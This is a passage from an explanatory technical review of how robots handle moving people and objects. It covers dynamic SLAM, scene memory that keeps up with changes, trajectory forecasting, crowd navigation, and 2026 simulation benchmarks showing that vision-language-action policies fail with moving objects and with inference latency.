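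The door frame will still be there on the robot's next trip, but the child may be in view for only a second before she disappears behind a trolley and comes out on the other side. The software then has to decide whether the child who comes out is the one who went in, a problem known as data association. If two children cross behind the trolley and the software mixes them up, it will calculate a sudden turn that neither of them made. Data association also goes wrong with static landmarks, and Cadena and colleagues count it among the main causes of SLAM failures. With those landmarks, though, the robot can at least check a match against a map that hasn't changed.

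Her intentions, which no sensor measures, are harder still to work out.

### Deleting everything that moves

Moving objects also distort the robot's estimate of its own position. If it uses a passer-by's jacket as a landmark and the jacket moves 20 centimetres to the left, the sum above fits about as well with the robot having moved 20 centimetres to the right. SLAM systems can usually reject a few such points because they don't fit with the others, but this may fail in a crowd, where most of the points may be moving.

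The common remedy is to find the moving objects and remove them. Bescos, Fácil and colleagues (2018), in *DynaSLAM*, built an influential version for depth cameras, which works like this:

1. A neural network marks every pixel that belongs to a person, an animal or a vehicle, whether or not it is moving.
2. The system makes a quick estimate of the camera's position from the remaining pixels.
3. It compares the image with five earlier ones of the same area. If a surface is more than 40 centimetres nearer than they predict, the system marks it as well. This catches objects that the network ignores, such as a book in someone's hand or a chair that someone is pushing.
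4. It removes everything marked, and computes the exact camera position and extends the map from what is left.
5. It fills the holes with background from up to 20 earlier images, so that the final picture shows the room without the people.

*CAOS-SLAM* (Borghi, Soares and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that also recognises moving objects its network was never trained on. Both groups compared their systems with a standard SLAM program, ORB-SLAM2 or ORB-SLAM3, which rejects a few bad points but does not handle moving objects separately. Each error below is the typical distance (root mean square) between the camera's estimated and true positions, given as the median of several runs.

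| Recording | Year | Standard SLAM | Moving objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people walking around an office | 2018 | 45.9 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Two people sitting and gesturing | 2018 | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm |
| A crowd indoors | 2026 | 49.8 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Four-legged robots, unfamiliar to the network | 2026 | 38.1 cm | 4.0 cm |
| A large box that repeatedly blocks the view | 2026 | 89.8 cm | 2.7 cm |
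| The same box as people put it down | 2026 | 29.9 cm | 22.8 cm |

When people walk about, removing them cuts the error by more than 90 per cent. *Adaptive Prior Scene-Object SLAM for Dynamic Environments* (2025) reports reductions of 92 to 97 per cent on similar recordings. When people sit still, removing them slightly increases the error, because the remaining points are further from the camera. Bescos and colleagues saw the same effect on streets full of parked cars. The last row shows that the method needs something static in view.

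Newer systems have hardly improved on the 1.5-centimetre error reported for the walking recording in 2018. *VAR-SLAM* (2025) reports the same figure for the two best newer systems in its comparison. Since 2018, systems have mostly improved in speed and in handling unfamiliar objects. DynaSLAM's network and its comparison with earlier images together took more than 0.4 seconds per image, while the system of Borghi and colleagues processes about 30 images a second on a laptop. It runs its slow, thorough search for objects only when the camera has moved or turned noticeably, and tracks known objects between searches. When it ran the thorough search on every image, it processed about two images a second and was no more accurate overall.

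So a robot can improve its localisation by discarding information about moving objects, which it needs for situational awareness. In the corridor, DynaSLAM would give the hospital robot an accurate position and a picture of the corridor with the child painted out. *A Stereo Visual SLAM System Using Object-Level Motion Estimation and Geometric Filtering* (2026), a paper on driving, notes that SLAM systems for dynamic scenes still often discard moving points or give them less weight.

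Robots with such software can still detect people if engineers run a separate detector alongside SLAM, much as the drone in the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues runs an object tracker. But position error on these benchmarks doesn't measure how well a robot keeps track of anyone else, so a system can get an excellent score by treating the child as noise.

### Following the objects instead

Morris, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DynoSAM* that removing moving objects from the calculation discards crucial information. They estimate the objects' movements together with the camera's position and the static map. The number of unknowns stays manageable because all points on a rigid object move together, and any rigid movement can be described with six numbers, three for the shift and three for the rotation. If the camera tracks 20 points on a trolley, each new image adds 60 measured coordinates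 but only six unknowns for the trolley's movement. The robot works out its own movement from the walls and can then tell how much of the apparent motion was the trolley's.

A running child is harder to track than a rigid object because her arms and legs move separately. Even for rigid objects, Morris and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on the best way to set up the calculation.

The system of Borghi and colleagues also estimates a moving object's position and speed before deleting the object from the SLAM calculation. It uses a Kalman filter, a form of Bayes filter, and assumes that the object's velocity is constant between images. They tested the system with a camera on a four-legged robot while two other four-legged robots and a person moved around the room, and compared its estimates with those of a motion-capture system. The camera's own position was off by 2 to 20 centimetres,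 depending on the scene, and the positions of the others by 7 to 38. When the person walked about at random, the errors were 3 centimetres for the camera and 17 for the person.

Part of this difference arises because the system treats the middle of an object's visible surface as its position, and that point shifts with the viewing angle. The estimated position of the larger of the two robots was off by 24 centimetres even when the robot stood still and the error in the camera's own position was 2 centimetres. In one scene, the error in the person's position was slightly smaller than the error in the camera's. The test therefore shows that tracking others is usually less accurate, but the exact ratio means little.

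The system does not recognise objects that come back into view, which is a more worrying limitation in the corridor. If a child runs behind a trolley, the system may treat her as a new object when she reappears, so the robot has to measure her speed again when she is already closer.

Borghi and colleagues also point out that the robot calculates the positions of others from its own, so an error in its own position carries over to theirs. This is a good reason to have solved localisation first.

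### Maps that keep up with changes

Objects can also move while the robot is elsewhere. *Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch milk from the kitchen. Someone has moved the milk, but the robot doesn't notice in time and drives to the place recorded on its map.

A 3D scene graph is one kind of map that can represent such changes. Its nodes are things such as rooms, objects and people, and its links are relations such as "in", "on" or "connected to". If someone moves the milk from the fridge to the table, the software can replace one link and leave the rest of the map unchanged. A hospital robot's scene graph could also record which door leads to the playroom. Bavle and colleagues regard a generalised scene graph as a promising way to connect the separate pieces of situational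 awareness.

Updating such a graph can be very slow. In *DREAM*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 113 to 128 seconds per update for DovSG, a scene graph designed for changing rooms. The updates take this long largely because DovSG repeatedly calls large vision-language models. A graph can also include moving objects without being much use for forecasting. Morris and colleagues note that Khronos, a mapping system that covers both short-term movement and lasting changes, does not use estimates of how the objects are moving.

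*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler structure. The robot divides space into small cubes. For each occupied cube, it stores the time the camera last saw it and a list of numbers from a vision-language model that can be compared with a phrase like "red cup". As the robot drives, it adds cubes for new surfaces. If the map contains an object but the camera now detects the wall behind it, the software deletes the object's cubes. It does this only within 2 metres, because the depth camera is less accurate further away. The robot stops every 0.7 to 1 metre to look around and plan again. If it can't find an object in the map, it explores to look for it.

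Liu and colleagues tested this in a kitchen, a games room and a meeting room, with 10 requests in each to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. They rearranged each room three times. DynaMem completed 70 per cent of the 30 tasks, while OK-Robot, an earlier system with a fixed map, completed 30 per cent. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, about 52 to 83 per cent and 17 to 48 per cent, but they don't overlap. OK-Robot failed in 16 trials because it could not find an object that had moved, and DynaMem failed for that reason in two.

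A robot with a fixed map predictably does badly when people move things, so it is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Deleting old cubes may also have mattered less than it seems. On recorded data, the success rate at locating objects was 71 per cent with deletion and 68 per cent without it. Five people doing the same task averaged 82 per cent. In two New York flats, the robot completed 9 of 17 tasks, which gives a confidence interval of about 31 to 74 per cent for its success rate. Four of the eight failures were in navigation, and the other four happened while the robot was picking up or placing the object.

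Yan and colleagues then compared DynaMem with their own system, DREAM, on a harder test. DREAM builds on the same kind of memory, but it also corrects the stored objects when the robot revises its estimate of where it has been, and uses a multimodal language model to check that it has found the right object. Both systems ran on the same robot, with the same SLAM software and low-level controls. In four laboratory rooms of 64 to 168 square metres, the robot had to find an object, pick it up, find a container and put the object in it. A person moved the object after the robot first located it.

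| | Full tasks completed | 95% interval | Time per memory update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 51.5–72.3% | 0.43–0.53 s |
| DynaMem | 39 of 80 (48.8%) | 38.1–59.5% | 0.82–2.38 s |

DREAM did better in all four rooms, but if the two systems were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The difference in update times is much clearer. DynaMem slowed down as its memory filled, but DREAM hardly slowed because it discards redundant observations.

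These trials are the best evidence here that robots can cope with changes to their surroundings, but the changes were easy to handle. Someone moved the object and put it down, and the robot had to find out that it was no longer in the old place. The robot did not have to catch the object in mid-air or predict where the person would put it. DREAM takes about half a second to update its memory. A child running at 2 metres per second covers about a metre in that time, so the cubes marking her position would be out of date before the robot had stored them.

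### Forecasting people and vehicles

A separate field, usually called trajectory prediction, studies how to forecast where things will be. Its researchers typically start from recordings in which everyone's position is already known. In the most common pedestrian benchmark, which combines recordings from ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus, a model receives 3.2 seconds of each person's path, seen from above, and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. A robot in a corridor has a lower viewpoint and may see less than 3.2 seconds of a person's path before it has to predict the rest.

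Constant-velocity projection, which assumes that each person will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction, is a surprisingly hard baseline to beat. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2020) found that it outperformed the leading neural networks of the time on this benchmark. Most people in the recordings were simply walking somewhere. The cases that matter most for safety, such as someone suddenly turning or starting to run, are rare and so have little effect on an average score.

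Errors grow quickly with the horizon, which is how far ahead in time the forecast looks. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for cars in Boston and Singapore, forecasts that assumed constant velocity were off by about 0.3 metres after one second and 2.7 metres after four. The paper's neural network, which took account of the road and other road users, reduced the four-second error to 2.2 metres, which is still more than the width of a car. Newer networks do better, but any forecast is limited by decisions that the driver has yet to make.

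A single path is therefore often the wrong kind of forecast. Suppose the child will run on across the corridor with probability 0.6, which takes her 2 metres from the door within a second, and otherwise turn back to the door. The average of the two is a child 1.2 metres from the door, in the middle of the corridor, where she is unlikely to be in either case. A network that learns to make its average error as small as possible tends to produce exactly this sort of compromise. Most forecasters now produce several paths instead, ideally each with a probability:

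p(path) = Σ_g p(g) · p(path | g)

where g is what the person intends to do, such as crossing or turning back. For vehicles, the lanes narrow down the options, since a car at a junction can usually turn left, turn right or go straight on.

When a network predicts several possible paths, the usual scoring method makes the predictions look more useful than they are. Many pedestrian studies let the network predict 20 paths and score only the one closest to what happened, and large driving benchmarks commonly do the same with six. The robot doesn't know in advance which path is right. If the 20 paths are spread across the whole corridor, one of them will be close to the truth, but the full set is of little use for working out where the robot can safely go.

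People also react to one another. Two people walking towards each other both move aside a little, so a forecast for one depends on the other. Social LSTM (2016), an early network of this type, let the forecasts for neighbouring pedestrians influence each other. The child's path also depends on what the robot does, so strictly speaking the robot can't forecast her path first and choose its own afterwards.

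### The freezing robot problem

Many planners still predict how people will move first and then choose the robot's path, and in a crowd this can bring the robot to a standstill. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

Suppose the hospital robot, 60 centimetres wide, meets two nurses side by side in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each nurse takes up half a metre, and the gap between them is 70 centimetres, just enough for the robot. But the robot will take three seconds to reach them, and by then each nurse may have drifted 30 centimetres to either side. Allowing for that, the robot can count on a gap of only 10 centimetres. There is even less room along the walls. Every path looks unsafe, so the robot stops, or turns round and takes an unnecessary detour.

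Trautman and Krause argued that a more precise forecast would not solve this, because a dense enough crowd has no gap even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk if the robot weren't there. If the nurses are 50 centimetres apart, the robot doesn't fit between them, however accurate its forecast. People get through such crowds all the time because others make room for them. The nurses will see the robot coming and move apart, or one will drop behind the other.

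Their solution was to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together:

p(all paths | z) ∝ ψ(all paths) · Πᵢ p(pathᵢ | z)

Here z stands for the observations so far, and the product contains the separate forecasts for each person and for the robot, which is heading for its goal. ψ is near zero if any two paths come too close at the same moment, and near one otherwise. This makes collisions improbable but leaves open who avoids them. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, in which the nurses probably each move over a little, and follows its own path from that combination.

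Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, with 488 runs through a busy university cafeteria. At close to 0.8 people per square metre, a version of the planner that also allowed for several possible destinations for each person did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not account for cooperation was unsafe more than three times as often. A simple reactive planner, which mostly responded to current obstacles, could not handle more than about 0.55 people per square metre.

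So a robot that expects people to make room can be safer and quicker than one that doesn't. But the people in this cafeteria were adults who could see the robot. A child looking over her shoulder won't move aside, and a patient on crutches may not be able to. If the robot counts on them to move, it drives straight at them. It can guard against this by moving forward slowly and checking whether people actually give way, another case where braking gently and looking again is worth the small delay.

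Later work has mostly trained networks to navigate simulated crowds, often with high scores. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2019), Chen, Liu and colleagues report success in nearly all test runs with five simulated pedestrians who ignored the robot, compared with 43 per cent for a standard collision-avoidance rule. But the simulated pedestrians avoided one another by a fixed rule, which a network can learn, and real people follow no such rule.

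Tests with real people are rarer, and their results are less encouraging. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a neural forecaster, Social GAN, on a self-balancing robot and had people walk around it in various ways in a laboratory. The network's forecasts were about as accurate there as on recorded data, yet the robot was no safer or more efficient than when the same planner assumed people would move at constant velocity. They concluded that forecasters may have to become substantially better before they help robots much in crowds. The robot may also not have needed better forecasts, because it kept correcting its path and the people around it did some of the avoiding. It couldn't rely on these advantages if it reacted more slowly or met someone who wasn't paying attention.

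## Simulation tests: why robot policies fail when objects move

A test in a real crowd rarely shows which part of a robot's software caused a failure, because people never walk through a room the same way twice. In a simulator, researchers can replay a scene exactly and change one thing, such as an object's speed or the policy's computing time. Five groups published such tests in 2026. They used robot arms that handle objects, but an arm taking a cup off a conveyor belt faces a small version of the corridor problem. It has to detect that the cup is moving, predict where it will be, and close its gripper there at the right moment.

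All five groups tested π0.5, the VLA whose reaction times appeared earlier. Most also fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on demonstrations of their own tasks.

### How far success falls

*Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DOMINO, a set of 35 tasks such as pressing a stapler or shaking a bottle. In the standard version, objects move in a straight line at up to 10 centimetres per second, a fifteenth of the hospital robot's speed. The policy π0.5 completed 44.8 per cent of its attempts when objects were still and 7.5 per cent when they moved. It had been trained only on still objects, but fine-tuning it on demonstrations with moving ones raised its success rate to just 9.6 per cent. Two other policies had similarly low success rates with moving objects and improved about as little after fine-tuning.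 On ten of the tasks, when objects could also change direction abruptly, π0.5 completed 1.6 per cent of its attempts.

Many of these tasks were hard for π0.5 even with still objects. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with easier ones. It used LIBERO, an established set of 40 simulated household tasks, and added invisible platforms that moved the objects at 3, 6 or 9 centimetres per second. The objects kept moving while the policies computed. Six policies that had never trained on moving objects completed between 94 and 99 per cent of attempts with still objects and between 27 and 58 per cent with moving ones. All six did worse at 9 centimetres per second than at 3. Training on moving objects helped π0.5 more in LIBERO-Dynamic than in DOMINO, but LIBERO-Dynamic's objects followed the same paths in training as in the test.

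A sudden change can also disrupt a policy even if the object stays still afterwards. In *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts a task normally. When its gripper gets close to the object, the simulator makes one change, such as moving the object, shifting the camera or placing an obstacle in the way. Each run is paired with another in which the robot makes exactly the same movements up to that moment but nothing changes. Across 8,000 such pairs, the change lowered the success rates of 14 policies by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The best policy, MolmoAct2, failed 1,336 of the 6,427 tasks that it completed when nothing changed, though it also completed 264 that it had otherwise failed. Moving the target object lowered success the most for 11 of the 14 policies.

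The table shows the results for π0.5.

| Test | Still or unchanged scene | Moving or changed scene | After training on moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO (Fang and colleagues) | 44.8% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| LIBERO-Dynamic (Ren and colleagues) | 96.9% | 57.8% | 69.3% |
| LIBERO-MAX (Zhang and colleagues) | 79.7% | 65.7% | not tested |

Delay in detecting the change explains only part of the drop in success in LIBERO-MAX. After a change, π0.5 typically executed just two more actions from its old plan before it took a new image. Zhang and colleagues also varied how often four of the policies took new images. At every setting, success was 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one.

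Some failures would have happened even if nothing had changed mid-task. A policy called X-VLA completed 68.2 per cent of its tasks with the usual camera position and 12.4 per cent when the camera shifted midway. It completed only 1.3 per cent when the camera was in the new position from the start, so it could not cope with that view. Some tasks may also have become impossible. Zhang and colleagues used automatic checks to ensure the altered scenes were physically sensible, but their human review of whether the tasks were still feasible was incomplete.

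### Acting late and ignoring motion

A robot may miss a moving cup because it computes too slowly or because it never uses the cup's speed. Testers can distinguish these faults by checking how the misses vary with speed. A robot that computes too slowly should do well with slow objects and worse with fast ones. A robot that ignores speed will learn a single timing, probably one that suits objects of medium speed, so it will reach too early for slow objects and too late for fast ones.

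*SWEEP-Bench* (Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies on moving objects. A simulated robot stands beside a conveyor belt and performs 80 tasks, such as picking things up, pushing them off, or placing something on a moving plate. The belt runs at 13 speeds from 10 to 40 centimetres per second. An object typically takes about 8 seconds to reach the robot at the lowest speed and 2 seconds at the highest. The researchers wrote a control program that receives each object's exact position and speed, and kept only tasks that it could solve at least 80 per cent of the time at four speeds across the range. They then fine-tuned eight policies on 16,000 demonstrations by this program.

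The simulator pauses while a policy computes, so inference latency cannot cause any of the failures, although the robot still moves for about 0.4 seconds before it takes a new image. Even with the pauses, π0.5 completed 46.1 per cent of its attempts on the moving belt, compared with 86.9 per cent for a version trained and tested on still objects.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of motion, because the version for still objects trained for about 1.8 times as many steps. A few of the tasks also differ in other ways when the belt stops. Even so, most of π0.5's failures on the moving belt were due to motion, since 71 per cent of them came from tasks that it could do at least 80 per cent of the time with a still object.

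Six of the eight policies did best at medium speeds. Using only the current image, π0.5 succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts at 10 centimetres per second, 57 per cent at 22.5 and 28 per cent at 40. Honda and colleagues watched a sample of episodes and labelled each failure by hand, without knowing which policy was responsible. At the lowest speed, these six policies failed in 48 per cent of the sampled episodes because they acted before the object arrived, while at the highest speed they failed in 69 per cent because they acted after it had passed.

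Slow computation may well explain why a robot that looks only every 0.4 seconds reaches too late for a fast object, but it cannot explain why a robot reaches too early. Policies that learned an average timing would be expected to fail in both ways.

Honda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speeds in the training data. A version of π0.5 trained only on belts running at 30 to 40 centimetres per second succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts at the top speed. The version trained on the full range of speeds succeeded in 19 per cent on the same tasks, although it had three times as much data. Every policy they retrained this way did best at the speeds it was trained on.

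The demonstrations also affect where the failures occur. The control program reaches for each object as soon as it comes into view, so it grasps slow objects further up the belt than fast ones. If it had waited at one fixed point, slow objects would have been easy even for a policy that ignored their speed. Honda and colleagues deliberately chose the harder version. A factory could make the task easier by having its robot always wait at the same place, but this would not help much in a corridor, where people don't follow a fixed path.

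### Why earlier images often do not help

A single image doesn't show how fast the belt is moving. Honda and colleagues therefore trained a second version of each policy that also received images from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier. The added images made it possible to work out the belt's speed, since a small program could estimate it to within about 1 centimetre per second by comparing two images.

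Only three policies benefited from the two earlier images. The table below shows these three and π0.5. The first figure in each cell is the success rate with the current image alone, and the second is the rate with the earlier images added.

| Policy | 10 cm/s | 25 cm/s | 40 cm/s | Average of 13 speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicVLA | 60 → 62% | 2 → 57% | 1 → 26% | 12.0 → 51.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 48 → 49% | 2 → 31% | 1 → 24% | 9.5 → 35.9% |
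| Cosmos Policy | 18 → 32% | 42 → 48% | 15 → 31% | 32.1 → 41.6% |
| π0.5 | 27 → 22% | 56 → 52% | 28 → 20% | 46.1 → 40.5% |

The four policies missing from the table either gained less than one point or lost points. The loss for π0.5 recurred when Honda and colleagues trained both versions twice more with different random seeds, so it was probably not due to chance in training.

To find out why, the researchers examined the networks with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity, in this case the belt speed, from the numbers in one layer of a network. Its accuracy, R², is 1 if its estimates are always right and 0 if they are no better than using the average speed every time. The researchers tested the probes on tasks they had not used to fit them.

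In the part of the network that produces the actions, R² was 0.99 for Cosmos Policy, 0.93 for Fast-WAM and 0.86 for DynamicVLA. The highest R² anywhere in the network was 0.58 for π0.5 and at most 0.21 for the other four policies. So the policies that gained nothing from the earlier images had mostly failed to extract a usable speed from them.

The three policies that succeeded had all learned from several images at a time before fine-tuning. Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM are world-action models built on video generators, and DynamicVLA was trained on moving objects. This is a plausible reason for their success, but the eight policies differ in many other ways. A probe also can't show that a network uses the speed when it chooses an action.

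Results from two of the other groups fit this explanation. Ren and colleagues trained two versions of a policy built on a video model. Practice with moving objects added 8.8 points for the version that received one image and 21.7 points for the version that received five images and a record of its own recent actions. Fang and colleagues found that giving earlier images to their policy, which was built on a vision-language model, made it perform worse. The policy completed 8.2 per cent of attempts at the DOMINO tasks with those images and 14.8 per cent when it instead received optical flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved between two images.

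Extra images can make a policy worse because they also show what the robot has just been doing. In demonstrations, a movement in progress usually continues, so a network can score well in training by continuing the arm's motion and making little use of information about the object. Honda and colleagues cite earlier research that found this behavior in policies trained by imitation.

### Giving the policy the speed

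If π0.5 fails because it doesn't use the belt speed, it should improve when it receives the speed as a number. Honda and colleagues tried this with four policies on 20 of the tasks, and all four improved, by 12 to 34 percentage points. π0.5 gained the most, rising from about 38 to 72 per cent, more than two thirds of the way to the 87 per cent it achieved on those tasks with still objects. It kept nearly all of the gain when the number came from the small program that estimates speed from two images.

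They then repeated the experiment with a real arm and a one-metre conveyor. The arm had to pick up a sponge, put a cube on a moving plate and push an apple off the belt, at four belt speeds from 5 to 20 centimetres per second. Each version of a policy made 120 attempts. An attempt scored 1 for completing the task, 0.5 for only touching the target and 0 otherwise. The scores below are averages, scaled to 100.

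| Information given to π0.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Current image | 28 |
| Current and two earlier images | 31 |
| The same images and the estimated belt speed | 66 |
| The same images and the true belt speed | 80 |

A remote computer ran the policy while the real arm kept moving, and its replies usually took 63 to 118 milliseconds. Giving π0.5 the object's speed didn't shorten this delay, so the rise from 31 to 80 must come from better use of motion. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a robot can see a moving object, have enough time to act, and still fail because it doesn't use the object's speed.

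An experiment by Fang and colleagues seems to contradict this. They gave another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the true future path of each moving object, and its success rate rose only from 9.1 to 10.3 per cent. It followed the objects better, but its arm jittered when it tried to handle them. Fang and colleagues blame this on the lack of earlier images. There may be a simpler reason. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 17.5 per cent of attempts when the objects stood still, so even a perfect forecast of their movement couldn't help it much.

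Speed information also isn't enough at the highest speeds. At 40 centimetres per second, DynamicVLA, Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts, even with earlier images. Probes could still distinguish neighbouring speeds inside their networks, so the policies had extracted the speed but couldn't turn it into a successful movement in time.

A constant speed is also the easiest kind of motion to use. In another part of the study, Honda and colleagues trained four policies on belts that sped up by 5 centimetres per second every second as the object passed the robot. The policies were given earlier images but no speed. Only Fast-WAM did better on the accelerating belt than on a steady one, while π0.5 did 31 points worse. Part of that drop occurred because the belt was still moving slowly when the robot reached for the object, but 13 points remained after the researchers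 corrected for this. The running child in the earlier example accelerates at 60 times the belt's rate.

### What inference latency adds

Policies fail even when the simulator is paused to remove latency. *RoboDyna* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm latency does by running identical episodes with and without the pause. Its 30 tasks involve two robot arms and objects that roll, bounce, slide or spin under simulated gravity and friction. For example, the robot has to catch a ball that comes off a ramp, put a ball into a wagon of a passing train, or switch off the heat before milk boils over.

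They tested π0.5, X-VLA and Fast-WAM after fine-tuning them on 3,500 demonstrations. None of them reached 20 per cent:

| Policy | Inference latency | Success, world paused | Success, world running |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 109 ms | 19% | 16% |
| X-VLA | 156 ms | 11% | 12% |
| Fast-WAM | 236 ms | 6% | 5% |

Latency changed the averages by at most 3 points, but it affected more individual episodes than that suggests, because a delay can make an arm miss one wagon and happen to meet the next. Among 700 matched pairs of episodes for each policy, the outcome differed in 85 for π0.5, 63 for X-VLA and 34 for Fast-WAM, or between 5 and 12 per cent. Since π0.5 succeeded in fewer than a fifth of its episodes, its 85 changes imply that roughly one in three of its successes in one condition was a failure in the other.

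Some of these changes may be due to chance, because π0.5 starts each prediction from random noise. Li and colleagues don't report how many outcomes change when the same policy runs twice under the same condition, so it is hard to tell how many of the 85 changes latency caused.

This experiment made a robot that was already very slow to react only 7 per cent slower, so it can't show that latency hardly matters. π0.5 executed all 50 actions of each chunk, at 60 milliseconds each, before it looked at the scene again. By the reaction-time formula given earlier, its worst-case reaction time was 3 seconds with the world paused and about 3.2 seconds with it running. The scores were also so low that they could not fall much further. Latency did more damage where timing mattered most, lowering π0.5's score by 15 points on tasks with repeating patterns, such as the train.

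Ren and colleagues show how much the result depends on chunk length. They tested a version of π0.5 that took 147 milliseconds to compute, and the robot stood still during each computation while the objects kept moving. They compared this with a hypothetical version that computed instantly.

| Actions between images | Share of time the robot stands still | Success lost to latency |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 16% | 2.4 points |
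| 2 | 60% | 25.3 points |

Latency can greatly hinder a robot that tries to look at its surroundings often, though it has little effect if the robot rarely looks. A robot that stops to compute after every two actions spends most of its time waiting.

Asynchronous inference avoids these pauses, but latency still limits how often the robot can use a new image. With asynchronous inference, π0.5 did best when it executed at most six actions from each chunk, succeeding in 48.4 per cent of attempts. When the limit was 16, it acted on older images and succeeded in 39.3 per cent. When the limit was four, it often ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, and succeeded in only 23.9 per cent. A faster computer might have let it use new images more often without running out of actions.

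Even so, latency accounts for only a small part of the overall fall in LIBERO-Dynamic. A faster version of π0.5, which took 60 milliseconds, succeeded in 55.9 per cent of attempts when it executed eight actions from each chunk. With no latency at all it succeeded in 59.3 per cent, still far below the 96.9 per cent it reached with still objects. (The two conditions also differ in how the robot passes from one chunk to the next, so the 3.4 points are only a rough measure.)

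### Following objects instead of forecasting

Li and colleagues also watched recordings of the RoboDyna episodes. π0.5 and X-VLA mostly followed the moving object, or waited where they could complete the task, and succeeded by trial and error. That can work when a ball rolls steadily, but it works badly when the right moment depends on a pattern, because the robot has to act before the wagon arrives.

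Fast-WAM can generate a video of what it predicts will happen, which gives a more direct view of its forecasts. When the scene started at rest and the robot set something in motion, for example by pressing a button, the videos were sometimes roughly right. When objects were already moving, the videos often showed an almost frozen scene or left out the moving object. Fast-WAM never completed a task when it had predicted the motion wrongly.

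This apparent failure of projection may begin earlier, with unused motion information. Fast-WAM appears to have started each video from a single image, and it was one of the policies that gained most from earlier images in the conveyor tests. The bad forecasts could also be a separate fault.

The usual measures of video quality also failed to reveal the problem. Fast-WAM's videos of repeating patterns matched the real scenes more closely than its videos of tasks like the boiling milk, yet it completed none of the pattern tasks and 20 per cent of the others. Most of each picture is background, so a video can get a good score while showing the ball in the wrong place.

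Some evidence suggests that training a policy to forecast helps. Fang and colleagues trained their policy to predict what the moving object would look like a short time later. It completed 11.7 per cent of attempts at the DOMINO tasks with optical flow alone, and 17.2 per cent when forecasting was added. On a real two-armed robot, their policy succeeded in 42 of 100 attempts at five tasks with moving objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 24. Both policies learned from the same 250 demonstrations on that robot, but theirs had already been trained in the simulator.

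People did much better at the RoboDyna tasks than the policies. Li and colleagues recruited 12 people with a background in robotics and let them steer the simulated arms with a keyboard, using the same camera views as the policies. After some practice, they completed 50.2 per cent of the hardest versions of the simple tasks and the ordinary versions of the household ones, compared with 14 per cent for the best policy. When they could move objects directly with a mouse, without the arms, they completed 77.1 per cent.

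π0.5 completed 7 per cent of tasks with repeating patterns and X-VLA completed none, while people completed 75 per cent with the mouse and 42 per cent with the arms. The keyboard clearly lowered people's scores, so the gap between the policies and a person with good controls is probably larger than the scores of 50 and 14 suggest.

Even the simplest human reactions take nearly twice as long as π0.5 needs to compute a chunk, so computing speed can't explain why people did better. Better forecasting may explain only part of the gap, because the participants could watch the scene constantly while π0.5 looked once every 3 seconds. To separate the effect of forecasting from that of constant observation, someone would have to repeat the RoboDyna tests with much shorter chunks.

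### What simulation leaves out

The policies in these tests are research models, mostly fine-tuned once by people other than their developers. For example, Honda and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT for 25,000 steps, while its developers had used about 150,000 for LIBERO. A company getting one robot to work on one conveyor would probably get better results, and could read the belt speed from the motor.

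The tests also apply mainly to policies that go directly from images to actions. A driverless car or delivery robot with a separate tracker usually calculates the speed of each object it tracks, as the drone in the textbook example does. It may get the speed wrong or make a poor forecast from it, but it is less likely to ignore speed.

The motion was simple, too. The objects in the two LIBERO tests and DOMINO moved at no more than about 10 centimetres per second or jumped once to a new place, and even the fastest conveyor ran at a third of normal walking speed. DOMINO's moving objects follow a scripted path even when the robot knocks them. RoboDyna's balls bounce more realistically, but they don't choose where to go or react to the robot as people do, so a policy that learned to catch every ball could still be poor at predicting a child's movements.

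Results can also change on real equipment. In the conveyor study, earlier images raised Fast-WAM's average score on the real arm from 44 to 52, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect varied between tasks, with the score rising from 11 to 48 for picking up the sponge but falling from 54 to 29 for pushing the apple.

Above all, these simulation tests don't measure whether a failure would hurt someone. The success rates count the same failure whether the arm stops harmlessly or swings into a space where someone's hand might be. DOMINO has a second score that deducts a fifth if the robot hits surrounding clutter, but the deduction is the same for a light touch and a hard blow.

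## Experiments on making robots react sooner

With asynchronous inference, each new action chunk is already out of date when it arrives. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) measures the delay from when the robot takes in an image to when the new actions are ready for the motors, so the delay includes network transfer time as well as the model's computing time.

Suppose the delay is 0.12 seconds, the gripper is moving at 50 centimetres per second, and the cup it is chasing is moving along a belt at 20 centimetres per second. By the time the chunk is ready, the gripper has moved 6 centimetres and the cup 2.4. If the robot executes the chunk from its first action, the gripper may jerk back towards its old position, and every later action happens 0.12 seconds late. The robot can get back on schedule by skipping the actions meant for the time that has passed. But the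 policy computed the remaining actions from an image in which the cup was 2.4 centimetres further back, so they are right only if the policy allowed for the cup's motion.

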